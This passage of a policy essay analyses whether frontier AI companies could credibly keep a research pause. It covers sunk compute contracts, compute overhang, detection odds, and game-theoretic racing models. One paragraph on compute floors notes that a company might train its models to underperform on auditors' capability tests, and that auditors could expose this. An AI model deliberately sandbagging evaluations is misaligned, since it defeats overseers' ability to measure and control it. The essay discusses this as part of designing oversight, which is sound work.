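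These losses make a pause less credible even when they fall on outsiders, because suppliers, lenders and shareholders would all have reasons to press for an early end to it. Those reasons would be weaker if the pause limited only research and let construction continue. The debts also give a government a reason to waive a penalty, because the penalty could bankrupt a large borrower and spread losses through the financial system. The possibility of a waiver lowers L in the compliance condition (G ≤ p × L).

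### Do sunk costs force a company to race?

A cost is sunk if nobody can recover it, whatever they decide next. Suppose a laboratory pays $40 billion a year for compute under contracts it cannot cancel, and uses half of that compute for research. During a pause, it could leave the research chips idle or use them to serve customers. If serving customers recovered 60% of the cost of those chips, the laboratory would get back $12 billion a year.

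| Use of the research chips | Bill | Revenue this year | Shortfall | What the company gets for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research continues | $20 billion | None | $20 billion | A better model later |
| Chips stand idle | $20 billion | None | $20 billion | Nothing |
| Chips serve customers | $20 billion | $12 billion | $8 billion | More sales of existing models |

The laboratory loses $20 billion if its chips sit idle and $8 billion if it moves them to customers. Continuing its research also costs $20 billion, so moving the chips to customers leaves it $12 billion better off in cash this year, but without the better model that the research would produce.

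The same reasoning works for any size of bill. Let B be the bill for the research chips, V the value of the research to the company, and R what the chips would earn from customers. If the company breaks the pause it ends up with V − B, and if it keeps the pause it has R − B. Its gain from breaking the promise, before any penalty or danger, is the difference:

G = (V − B) − (R − B) = V − R

A company that had committed twice as much money for the same chips would have the same reason to cheat, because it must pay the bill whether or not it cheats. If the research is worth $25 billion, the company gains $25 billion by resuming it when the chips would otherwise stand idle, but $13 billion when they could serve customers. With a 50% chance of being caught and a $30 billion loss if caught, the expected loss from cheating is $15 billion. The company would therefore break a pause that left its chips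 idle, but keep one that let it sell the computing time.

A great deal therefore depends on whether 60% is realistic. Suppose the laboratory already earns $40 billion a year from the half of its compute that serves customers. Using the research chips to serve customers too would let it sell twice as much. If it had to cut its prices by 35% to find enough buyers, its revenue would rise to $52 billion, which is the extra $12 billion assumed above. If it had to halve its prices, it would still earn $40 billion, the same as if it had left the research chips idle.

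Demand looks strong enough to absorb some of the extra capacity. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, a pace that would double it in less than six months. But that growth depended partly on releasing new models, which a pause would stop. If every frontier company moved its research chips to customers at once, they would all cut prices to compete with one another.

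There might also be more research compute to move than the example assumes. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. These figures look too high compared with the $5.6 billion that Forlini gives for all compute in the second quarter, when costs were rising, so the research total may include other expenses. But if research does take most of the chips, a full pause would free several times the capacity that customers now use, and 60% would be too optimistic.

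People sometimes let sunk costs influence their decisions. The psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested this in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985) by giving a random discount to some buyers of theatre season tickets. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, even though both groups had already spent the money. A chief executive who has told shareholders that a $50 billion data centre will produce the next great model may feel a similar pressure to use it, and also has a reputation to protect. That would be a reason to expect some companies to end a pause too early, but an experiment on theatregoers is limited evidence of how a company's board, with accountants to advise it, would decide.

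### When the bills threaten the company

Spending commitments become relevant to a pause if pausing could leave the company unable to pay them. Anthropic is in little immediate danger of this. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its commitments come to $70.7 billion in the first year and average about $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. Its savings and the share sale would cover a little over two years of those payments if it had no revenue and no other costs. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is weak.

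OpenAI depends more on investors' patience. In its July presentation, it projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, even though it expected annual revenue to rise from roughly $36 billion to $350 billion. A pause that made investors doubt this growth could cut off money OpenAI needs to pay its suppliers. The company would then have a strong reason to resume research, or at least to look as if it soon would.

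Penalties also deter a company less when it is close to bankruptcy. Suppose a company has $5 billion left after its debts and faces a $30 billion fine for breaking a pause. Its shareholders can lose only the $5 billion, because creditors and the government bear the rest. They may prefer to risk the fine if secret research offers even a modest chance of a model that would rescue the company. Heavy fixed commitments can therefore make a company less trustworthy during a pause, though they don't affect its incentives while it is comfortably solvent.

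### How easily a company could start again

A laboratory can switch many of its chips from customers back to research, so the contracts that keep this capacity available also make a promise to pause easier to break. Giving up the capacity would make the promise more convincing, but it might help a competitor. Under the May contract, Anthropic could stop paying SpaceX after giving 90 days' notice. SpaceX said in its prospectus that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at one of the two sites where Anthropic rents capacity. Unless SpaceX had also joined the pause, it could use the returned chips for the work that Anthropic had stopped. Anthropic would then be unable to resume quickly, but the total compute available for frontier research would not fall.

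### Data centres as a signal to competitors

Companies may also build capacity to influence what others do. In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), the economist Michael Spence described an established firm that keeps more capacity than it needs. If a newcomer enters its market, the firm can use the spare capacity to produce more and push prices below the newcomer's costs, so newcomers who foresee this stay out.

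In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit questioned whether an established firm would carry out a threat to keep prices low if a competitor entered its market. Low prices would hurt the firm too, and once the competitor had arrived, the firm might do better to share the market. Dixit showed that investment can make the threat believable by lowering the cost of carrying it out. Suppose each unit of output requires $6 of capacity and $4 of labour and materials. Before the firm builds the capacity, another unit costs $10. Afterwards, the $6 is sunk and another unit costs only $4, so it becomes profitable to produce more than before. In Dixit's main model, the firm doesn't build capacity that it would leave idle, because a competitor would know that the firm had no reason to use it.

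Once a frontier company has paid for a data centre, running more experiments there costs it little beyond electricity and staff time. Competitors who see it building may expect it to do more research, and may build more data centres themselves. If the company later promises to pause, it will have to overcome those expectations.

But Dixit's result depends on the capacity having no other good use. If the firm in the example could rent out its $6 of capacity for $5, using it to produce another unit would cost $4 plus the $5 of lost rent, or $9, which is almost as much as the $10 it would have cost before the firm built the capacity. Most AI chips can serve customers, so buying them is weaker evidence that a company is determined to race than building a specialised factory would be. A huge training cluster at a company with few customers is stronger evidence.

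There is little evidence that AI companies build data centres mainly as a signal to discourage rivals. Amodei has given a more ordinary reason: Anthropic must arrange compute years before it knows what demand will be, and would lose customers to competitors if it had too little. Any company that did hope to discourage its rivals has had little success, since they have kept expanding. A company that wanted to signal restraint could negotiate the right to suspend payments during a recognised pause. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon allows cancellation only on narrow grounds, which signals the opposite.

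### Could slowing down together save money?

There is a reasonable financial argument for a joint slowdown. Each frontier company has to pay for its next model while also buying the compute to serve today's customers. A company that cuts its research alone risks losing those customers to a better model, but if all the companies cut back together, they might save some money and keep roughly the same market shares.

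Economists have long used cigarette advertising to make the same point. After the United States banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio in 1971, tobacco companies spent less on advertising and their profits rose. They had been using much of their earlier advertising to take customers from one another. AI research differs because better models also attract new customers and make new uses possible, so in a slowdown the industry would give up sales it might otherwise have made.

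A slowdown would also save a company money only on orders it has yet to place, because it would still owe what it has already promised to cloud providers. In the meantime, it could sell the computing time it would have used for research, as the hypothetical laboratory does for $12 billion. OpenAI may still have some room to cut spending, since its July projection was about $190 billion higher than the purchase commitments reported a month earlier. However, the two figures may cover different periods, and OpenAI may have signed more contracts since.

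Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, writes that a coordinated slowdown could ease financial pressure on companies, but that public evidence does not establish this as the motive for the calls to slow down. Amodei's essay appeared while lenders were pulling back, which hints at a financial motive. However, Anthropic had ample cash and fast-growing revenue, and it reported larger compute commitments in November than in October. A company trying urgently to cut its bills would be unlikely to add to them, though Anthropic may have signed the new commitments to meet customer demand while hoping to spend less on research.

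If pausing would save the companies money, their promises to pause would be easier to believe, because each would have its own reason to hold back as long as the others did. But the saving would not stop a company from resuming once it suspected a competitor of doing so, because staying paused would then mean giving up customers as well as research.

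## Can a company pause its research while it keeps adding computing power?

A company that stops improving its models can still open new data centres and sell the computing time to customers. Most proposals for a slowdown would allow this. It makes a pause easier to promise, because the company's business can keep growing. But the company also keeps adding chips that it could use for research if it broke its commitment.

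### Four options that leave construction alone

The AI Futures Project set out four options for the US government in August 2026. The first is a pause, during which companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. The group regards the pause as a stopgap, which the government would later replace with either the compute floors (70% for customers, 25% for safety research) or the nine-month lag, both described earlier. The group prefers the fourth option, a cap on risk, but thinks it would be the hardest to run well. In its example, each company could run no more than about a 1% chance per month of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover.

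None of these options limits the number of chips a company may own, but they would affect how many it wants to buy.

| Option | Demand for new data centres | What an inspector must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | Falls at first, as research chips move to customers, then follows sales | That no chips train or improve models, and that the customers are real outsiders |
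| Compute floors of 70% and 25% | May rise, because each extra chip for capability research requires 19 others | What each block of compute is doing, and whether the company publishes its safety research |
| Nine-month lag | Unchanged or higher, because more chips can make up for weaker assistants | Which models take part in AI research |
| Cap on monthly risk | Could rise or fall, since safer methods may need more chips | The danger itself, as outside assessors judge it |

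A full pause would free much of a company's computing power at once. If research takes 60% of its compute, as Epoch AI's spending estimate for Anthropic in 2025 suggests, moving all of it to customers would multiply the capacity available to them by 2.5. At the rate Anthropic's revenue grew in the third quarter of 2026, customers would fill that capacity in about seven months, though they would probably buy more slowly if no new models were coming out. Inspectors would worry most about sham customers, such as an outside firm that uses the company's models to generate training data and sells it back. The company could also save its customers' conversations to train on later. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce the pause if the penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors who work inside the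 company.

Compute floors give a company a reason to buy more chips of every kind. If it may use only 5% of its chips for capability research, a larger total lets it do more of that research. The group would start the safety floor at about 5%, low enough that little would go wrong if the company used all of that compute to improve capabilities, and raise it once the publication rules worked. Auditors would also test the company's unreleased models to see how fast they were improving. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably expose this by training the models further on research tasks.

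Under the nine-month lag, auditors would decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. The risk cap would require harder judgments, because risk can't be measured directly. Several assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate the risk, and the government would take a weighted average. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure these assessors, and it admits that a government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. The cap might also increase demand for chips, because a company could lower its assessed risk by switching to safer methods that need ten times as much compute.

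### Why a late start gets cheaper

Compute overhang builds up because the same research takes a smaller part of a larger stock of chips. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much smaller. He models one laboratory as it advances from an AI that fully automates software engineering to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. Capability, written F, rises from 0 to 1 along the way, at this rate:

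dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the laboratory's total compute and x is the share it uses for capability research, so xK is its research compute. The exponent ε determines how much research speeds up as research compute grows. Gan sets it at one half, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. φ(F) is the productivity of research when the laboratory's best model has capability F. It rises tenfold between the two milestones because better models help build their successors.

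Compute grows at a steady rate g, so over τ months it is multiplied by e^(gτ). Suppose that the laboratory does no capability research for τ months and then begins. Gan calls the next equation the replay identity:

x₀e^(−gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

The right-hand side is the research compute of a laboratory that started on time, uses a share x₀ of its chips for research, and is u months into the work. The left-hand side is the research compute of a laboratory that started τ months late and is at the same stage. The late laboratory owns e^(gτ) times as much compute as the first did at that stage, so it can divide its research share by e^(gτ) and still have the same research compute. It therefore reaches every level of capability exactly τ months after the laboratory that started on time.

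In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. A laboratory that would have used half its compute for research can start a year late and do the same research with one eighth of its compute at that point (½ ÷ 4). According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's computing power grew about that fast in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute grew more slowly, tripling in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, though growth in new chips can differ from growth in the installed stock. If a laboratory's whole stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would need one fifth of its compute to start a year late (½ ÷ 2.5).

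| Growth in compute per year | Research share needed after one year | Research share needed after two years | Delay in finishing if research resumes at half of all compute after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 12 months |
| 2.5-fold | 20% | 8% | 6.7 months |
| 3-fold | 17% | 6% | 6.1 months |
| 4-fold | 12.5% | 3% | 5.2 months |

The last column covers a laboratory that returns to using half its compute after the pause, so it works faster than it originally would have. A one-year pause then delays the final model by only about half a year. Gan calculates the 5.2-month delay, and the other delays come from the same formula, assuming that the work takes 18 months without a pause.

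The true overhang could be larger because engineers could keep reducing the compute needed to run existing models during a pause. Epoch AI finds that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A laboratory that relies mainly on agents for its research might need an even smaller share of its chips to restart.

Adding computing power also makes cheating harder to detect. At the start of the pause, a company that secretly kept to its old research schedule would have to hide half its chips. If its computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have to hide only a fifth after one year and 8% after two. The chance of being caught (p in the compliance condition G ≤ p × L) may therefore fall as the gain from cheating (G) rises.

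Fixed percentages become less restrictive for the same reason. If a company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 5% of it after two and a half years equals about half of what the company had at the start. To hold capability research at its original size, the government would have to cut the 5% allowance to 2% after one year. The AI Futures Project plans to adjust the floors as auditors measure new models, but companies would be asking to loosen the rule just when it needed tightening.

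### What the model implies for risk and customers

Gan built the model to find out whether a regulator can promise both a limit on danger and a limit on delay. He separates the monthly danger of operating a model at a given capability, h, from the danger of each advance to a stronger one, k. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces both:

Monthly danger = (h + k × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

A laboratory that moves slowly is exposed to the risk h for longer, but it has learned more by the time it reaches the most dangerous levels. Gan's preferred policy therefore puts the learning first. The laboratory spends a year using all its compute for safety research, then follows its old development path with one eighth of its compute and keeps the rest on safety. In his scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is about 30% less productive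 than in his central case. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had from the services over five years.

In a gentler version, customers lose 4.1% over five years. The laboratory does 7.5 months of safety research, then divides its compute into 21% for capability research, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. The risk is again 8%, but only if safety research is as productive as in the central case.

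These figures are illustrations. The 75% risk and the productivity of safety research rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. The losses to customers look small partly because he assumes compute keeps growing quickly, which makes the later years count for far more than the early ones. Over the first two years, customers lose about half the value of their services even under the gentler version. The stricter version might bankrupt a real company, since even Anthropic could pay for its compute for only a little over two years without revenue. Gan also assumes the laboratory obeys the rule, so his results don't show whether it would.

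Gan's figures do help to compare the promises a company might make. If a rule fixes the shares of compute, the company knows roughly how long it will be held back, but not how much safer the world will become. A risk cap limits the risk but leaves the length of the delay uncertain. Gan sets his cap so that it delays the laboratory by a year if safety research is as productive as he assumes. At half that productivity the delay is 25 months, and at a quarter it is 52. A company that promised to stay under a risk cap would therefore have more occasions to regret its promise. The nine-month lag seems mild by comparison, because in Gan's scenario it takes a lag of 21 months to delay a laboratory by one year.

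Gan finds that a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing during it, because the laboratory later spends less time at each dangerous level. This result goes against the usual fear about overhang, and it depends on the danger of each advance staying the same however fast the laboratory moves. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects unused compute to act as "dry tinder" that could set off a very fast takeoff when an agreement ends. A company that believed Gan's result would see less danger in restarting, and so would expect a larger net gain from breaking a pause.

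A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), compares two ways of finding compute for safety research. The laboratory can take it from customers, which leaves capability research on schedule, or from capability research, which delays better models. In the paper's main scenario, taking it from customers sacrifices less value. If the laboratory does so mostly in the early months, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the value of services over the 18 months. Cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. Companies might find taking compute only from customers easier to accept than a pause, since it does not slow capability research.

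The answer changes when a company already devotes most of its compute to research, because each chip it moves away from research then causes less delay. In Gan's model, this happens when research takes 64% of compute. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that includes free users and the company's internal use. From these figures, Gan concludes that Anthropic should get extra compute for safety by slowing its capability research. He also reports that any rule about compute shares would be hard to apply, because Anthropic manages its compute as one pool and its estimate that safety took about 6% of research compute relies on rough labels from a single week.

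### Would companies keep building during a pause?

Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rule. He acknowledges that a laboratory with no use for its spare chips "would eventually build less", but he expects this to happen too late to affect his results, which cover 30 months.

He is probably right about the first year. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives typical construction times of 12 to 18 months. It reported in February that five gigawatts of capacity were already under construction, after nearly six gigawatts opened in 2025. A company that announced a pause today would keep receiving data centres it had already ordered. It would also have to pay for much of that capacity under the contracts described in the previous section.

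After that, his assumption is weaker. If a company cancelled an ordinary site at the start of a pause, it would notice the missing chips well before 30 months. The assumption is stronger for the largest projects. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes an expansion in Abilene, Texas, that takes two years and a Meta site that takes four or five, and estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years.

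Companies do trim their plans when they become less sure of demand. Quartz reported that Amazon had paused talks on some new leases and that Microsoft had dropped plans for about two data centres' worth of capacity. Microsoft expected to spend $80 billion in a fiscal year at the time. Both companies kept the deals they had signed. The cuts were small, and the largest technology companies have since raised their spending far above $80 billion, so the episode shows only that companies can easily drop plans they haven't signed contracts for.

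A pause could reduce those plans further by lowering expected revenue, since new models attract much of the new business. Suppose that compute grows 2.5-fold in the first year of a pause, because the sites are already under way, but only by a quarter in the second, because the company has ordered less. After two years, the company would have 3.1 times its original compute, instead of 6.25 times with uninterrupted growth. It would need 16% of its chips to repeat its old research, rather than 8%. The fall in investment would halve the overhang by the end of the second year but wouldn't reduce it in the first.

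A pause might also encourage companies to add computing power. A company that expects research to resume on a known date will want as many chips as possible by then, and so will its competitors. Gan points out that compute floors add to this incentive, because a company can recover its old research speed by enlarging its total stock of chips. He compares this with pollution standards set per unit of output, which a firm can sometimes meet by producing more.

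Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how long investors expect the pause to last. They might finance data centres through a six-month pause if they hoped for a rush afterwards. If the pause had no end date, they would pay only for the capacity customers were likely to use. That could still be a lot, and a company could use it just as well for a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden return to research.

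### Limits on use and limits on building compared

The laboratory from the previous section can show how adding compute changes the compliance condition. Its research was worth $25 billion a year, and its research chips could earn $12 billion from customers instead, so it would gain $13 billion (G) by breaking the pause. Being caught would cost it $30 billion (L). Suppose now that its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and that the value of its research and the revenue from customers both rise with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes research speed does.

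| Months into the pause | Compute compared with the start | Gain from cheating (G) | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | $13.0 billion | 43% |
| 6 | 1.6× | $16.3 billion | 54% |
| 12 | 2.5× | $20.6 billion | 69% |
| 18 | 4.0× | $25.8 billion | 86% |
| 24 | 6.3× | $32.5 billion | No chance is high enough |

With a 50% chance of being caught, this laboratory would keep its promise for less than four months. After about 22 months, its gain from breaking the promise (G) would pass $30 billion, and even certain detection would not deter it. If it could add no chips and its algorithms did not improve, G would stay near $13 billion, and a 43% chance of detection would be enough to deter it throughout.

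The table probably exaggerates the problem because it holds L fixed. A company that sells more computing time each month also has more business to lose in a scandal. If L grew as fast as G, the required chance of detection would not change. A fine set in dollars will fall behind as the company grows, while one set as a share of revenue will at least rise with revenue. Lawmakers who want to permit construction during a pause should therefore prefer fines based on revenue.

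Limits on building do more harm because they affect everyone who uses AI. In Gan's model, the value customers get from a service rises with the square root of the compute behind it. By the end of a one-year freeze on new chips, customers would get 37% less value per month than if compute had grown 2.5-fold. Builders and chip suppliers would also lose work, so the government would face steady pressure to lift the freeze.

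A limit on building also acts slowly. If it covers only new sites, sites already under construction will keep opening for a year or more, so the limit would do almost nothing during a six-month pause. A limit on installing chips would act sooner, but it would leave companies paying for empty buildings.

The length of the pause should therefore decide which kind of limit to use. For up to about a year, a limit on use with good inspection is better, since most of the new capacity would arrive anyway and selling it to customers reduces the reward for cheating. For a pause of several years, a limit on use alone leaves too much capacity available for a breakout. The same difficulty arises between countries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that the time a rival needs to catch a paused leader falls from 12 months to under six after two years. The AI Futures Project treats unused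 compute as a more serious problem for a long international agreement than for a pause by American companies alone, which it expects could last about a year.

### Giving the spare chips to safety research

Some supporters of a slowdown propose using the spare capacity for safety research. The new chips would help make later models safer, and the pause would achieve more the longer it lasted. Gan's model strongly supports this idea. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause that moves the research chips to safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 55 percentage points, compared with 12 points if the chips serve customers instead. Even if a fifth of the safety compute also advanced capabilities, the reduction would be 49 points.

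Extra computing power can speed up safety research only so much, however. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns, so raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. In the main version of his model, learning depends on the share of compute that safety receives rather than the amount, so adding chips doesn't speed up learning unless the share also rises. If the amount matters too, which seems likely for work such as testing very large models, the case for adding chips during a pause is stronger.

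The company would also have to give up revenue, because chips used for safety research don't earn the $12 billion that the example laboratory could get from customers. Unless the company places some value on the safety work, its gain from breaking the pause goes back up from $13 billion to $25 billion. If it values the work at $5 billion, the gain is $20 billion, still more than the $15 billion it expects to lose by cheating with a 50% chance of being caught. Safety research may be the best use of the chips for the public, but using them to serve customers gives the company a stronger incentive to keep the pause. A government could make up the difference by paying for the compute.

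The chips would also stay close to the people best able to misuse them. A team that trains models to study their faults keeps much of the code and skill needed to train better ones. The AI Futures Project's publication rule would discourage such misuse, but a company won't want to run experiments on its best models if it must publish the details, so the published research may concern older systems. The group would let companies keep some details secret with auditors' approval, and meet the safety floor by donating compute to outside nonprofits. A company would find it harder to take back donated compute quietly, because the researchers using it would notice.

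Successful safety research would also make the company more tempted to resume, because its next model would seem less dangerous. Resuming would do less harm if the research had really made the model safer. The greater worry is that, after a year of safety work and with more chips than ever, the company persuades itself that the work is finished when it isn't.

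## Why would one company slow down if its competitors might not?

A company deciding whether to slow down has to guess what its competitors will do. An Axios news report, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026), compared this position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

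### The race as a two-company game

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. Each number is the value of one outcome to a company, taking the danger into account.

| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 2 each |

Company A does better by racing, whatever company B does. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by slowing. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Promising to slow down doesn't help, because each company still gains by breaking its promise.

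Real companies compete over many rounds, perhaps one for each generation of models, and can punish each other for cheating. Suppose each company slows down until the other races, and then races for good. A company that cheats gains 1 in the first round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Let w be the weight it gives to a payoff one round ahead, so that a payoff two rounds ahead counts for w², and so on. It has no reason to cheat if

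1 ≤ w + w² + w³ + … = w / (1 − w)

which is true when w is at least one half. This is the compliance condition (G ≤ p × L) with a rival that is certain to notice and with retaliation in place of a fine.

Spare compute could raise the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 6, because a company with idle chips can get further ahead before its rival responds. By cheating, the company would then gain 3 in the first round and still lose 1 in each later round, so w would have to be at least three quarters. But the rival also has spare chips and could retaliate harder. If that lowered the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, w would only have to be at least three fifths.

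The weight, w, reflects both a company's impatience and the chance of another round. With six-month rounds and a discount rate of 10% a year, impatience alone would lower w only to about 0.95. A company is more likely to fall short of the required weight because it expects the contest to end soon, or because its rival would be slow to notice cheating. With the original payoffs, the required weight rises to 0.84 if the rival needs four rounds to notice.

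Patience makes a lasting slowdown possible but does not guarantee it. Two patient companies will still race if each expects the other to, since neither gains by slowing down alone.

### Why a decisive lead removes the threat

Retaliation deters a cheater only if the other company can still compete afterwards. Recursive self-improvement might prevent that. If the cheater's models began to do most of its research and improved faster with each generation, the rival might never catch up, however hard it raced. The cheater would then get 4 in every round instead of the 3 it would get for slowing down, so it would have no reason to keep its promise, however much it valued future rounds.

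Even a chance of a decisive lead weakens the deterrent effect of retaliation. Suppose cheating has a one in four chance of producing a decisive lead worth 4 a round, and otherwise starts a race worth 2 a round. The cheater can then expect 2.5 in each later round, only half a point less than if it had kept its word, and the weight it must place on later rounds for retaliation to deter it rises from one half to two thirds. If the chance of a decisive lead is one in two, the cheater can expect 3, the same as if it had kept its word, so retaliation no longer deters it.

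The threat of retaliation may weaken well before any company has a lead that makes retaliation useless. A company that expects retaliation to be useless next year has little reason to fear it this year. Agreements to slow down are therefore easier to sustain early, while every company still expects its rivals to be able to retaliate.

### When the danger depends on the leader

The simple game fixes the payoffs, but the danger from AI depends on how far the companies have gone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete stop to a maximum. A safety threshold, representing what safety researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fraction g of that maximum speed, and pacing means staying level with it. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently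 end their profits.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting joint restraint is impossible, because either firm does better by racing however the other responds.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing.
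- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and permanent racing cannot.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety progresses at nine tenths of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps pace with safety then gives up little growth.

In the top range, the danger is high enough that a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never will. This differs from the simple game, in which racing is always the better choice in a single round. The danger comes from the most advanced model, so the leader's restraint protects both firms until the follower catches up. The choice can be close in the middle range too. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down alone until its rival draws level ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

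Pacing also requires less patience from the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because each sees the other's speed immediately and a cheater never gets a round of racing alone. In the middle range, the threat of a race sustains pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing together to racing together. But two firms already far above the threshold may keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to disaster in the meantime.

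Secrecy weakens the agreement. If firms can hide new models until deployment, pacing in the middle range lasts only if the delay before deployment is short enough. The paper assumes that hidden models are harmless until deployed, which is doubtful because an internal OpenAI prototype took part in the Hugging Face incident. A firm that feared harm from its own hidden models would gain less by racing in secret.

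### Three laboratories and a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) extends his model of a single laboratory to three competitors. Each chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, while safety research always gets 5%. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain. If they avoid catastrophe, one wins a commercial prize. A one-year lead over two equally advanced rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

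A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the danger by enough. Gan measures this as a reduction in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. With N laboratories, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the value at stake, and a number κ for how much each month's lead improves the odds, the required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × ½ = 8.25%

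for each month of delay. If one rule set the same share for all three, the required reduction would be only r, or 0.25%. A laboratory acting alone counts just a third of the danger that its speed adds, and it hopes to take the prize from the others. Under a common rule they finish together, so speed no longer affects who wins.

| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
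|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One nearly stops, two respond | 0.06% and 35% | Differs by laboratory | 57% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Separate choices, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

If only one of the three laboratories nearly stops, the reduction in risk is 27% of what it would be if the same rule bound all three. Its rivals slow down somewhat because its restraint changes their odds of winning the prize, whereas in the simple game they would continue at full speed. If the prize were smaller, they might speed up instead.

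Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. His result is more pessimistic than that of the repeated game, largely because the laboratories in his model choose their research shares once and cannot retaliate. Real companies can change course when a competitor releases a surprisingly strong model. How much this helps depends on whether they discover the competitor's lead before it becomes decisive.

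Gan also assumed the speed of the race, choosing κ so that competing laboratories would put half their compute into research. If he starts from a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, a competing laboratory requires a reduction of 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, which matters a great deal to a company with large bills.

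Whether a company would slow down depends heavily on how many competitors it has. In the main scenario, if there were two laboratories, each would use 11% of its compute for capability research, but if there were four, each would use 95%, which is all the compute left after safety. A promise that two companies could keep might therefore fail once a third or fourth reached the frontier.

Gan finds that if AI companies immediately published all their capability research, they would slow down as much as they would under a common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign competitors could read whatever was published. Gan expects no such slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no penalties and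 no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

### Conditional pauses, and who decides when the condition is met

A conditional pause protects a company from being left with nothing. If each company could see the other's choice and match it at once, they would either both slow down and get 3 each or both keep going and get 2 each, so both would slow down even in a single round.

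*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic said "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This wording is a forecast, which leaves Anthropic some room to change its mind. The company wants several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to check on one another.

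The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown in September, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Supporting a joint slowdown is a weaker commitment than promising to stop once particular competitors have stopped.

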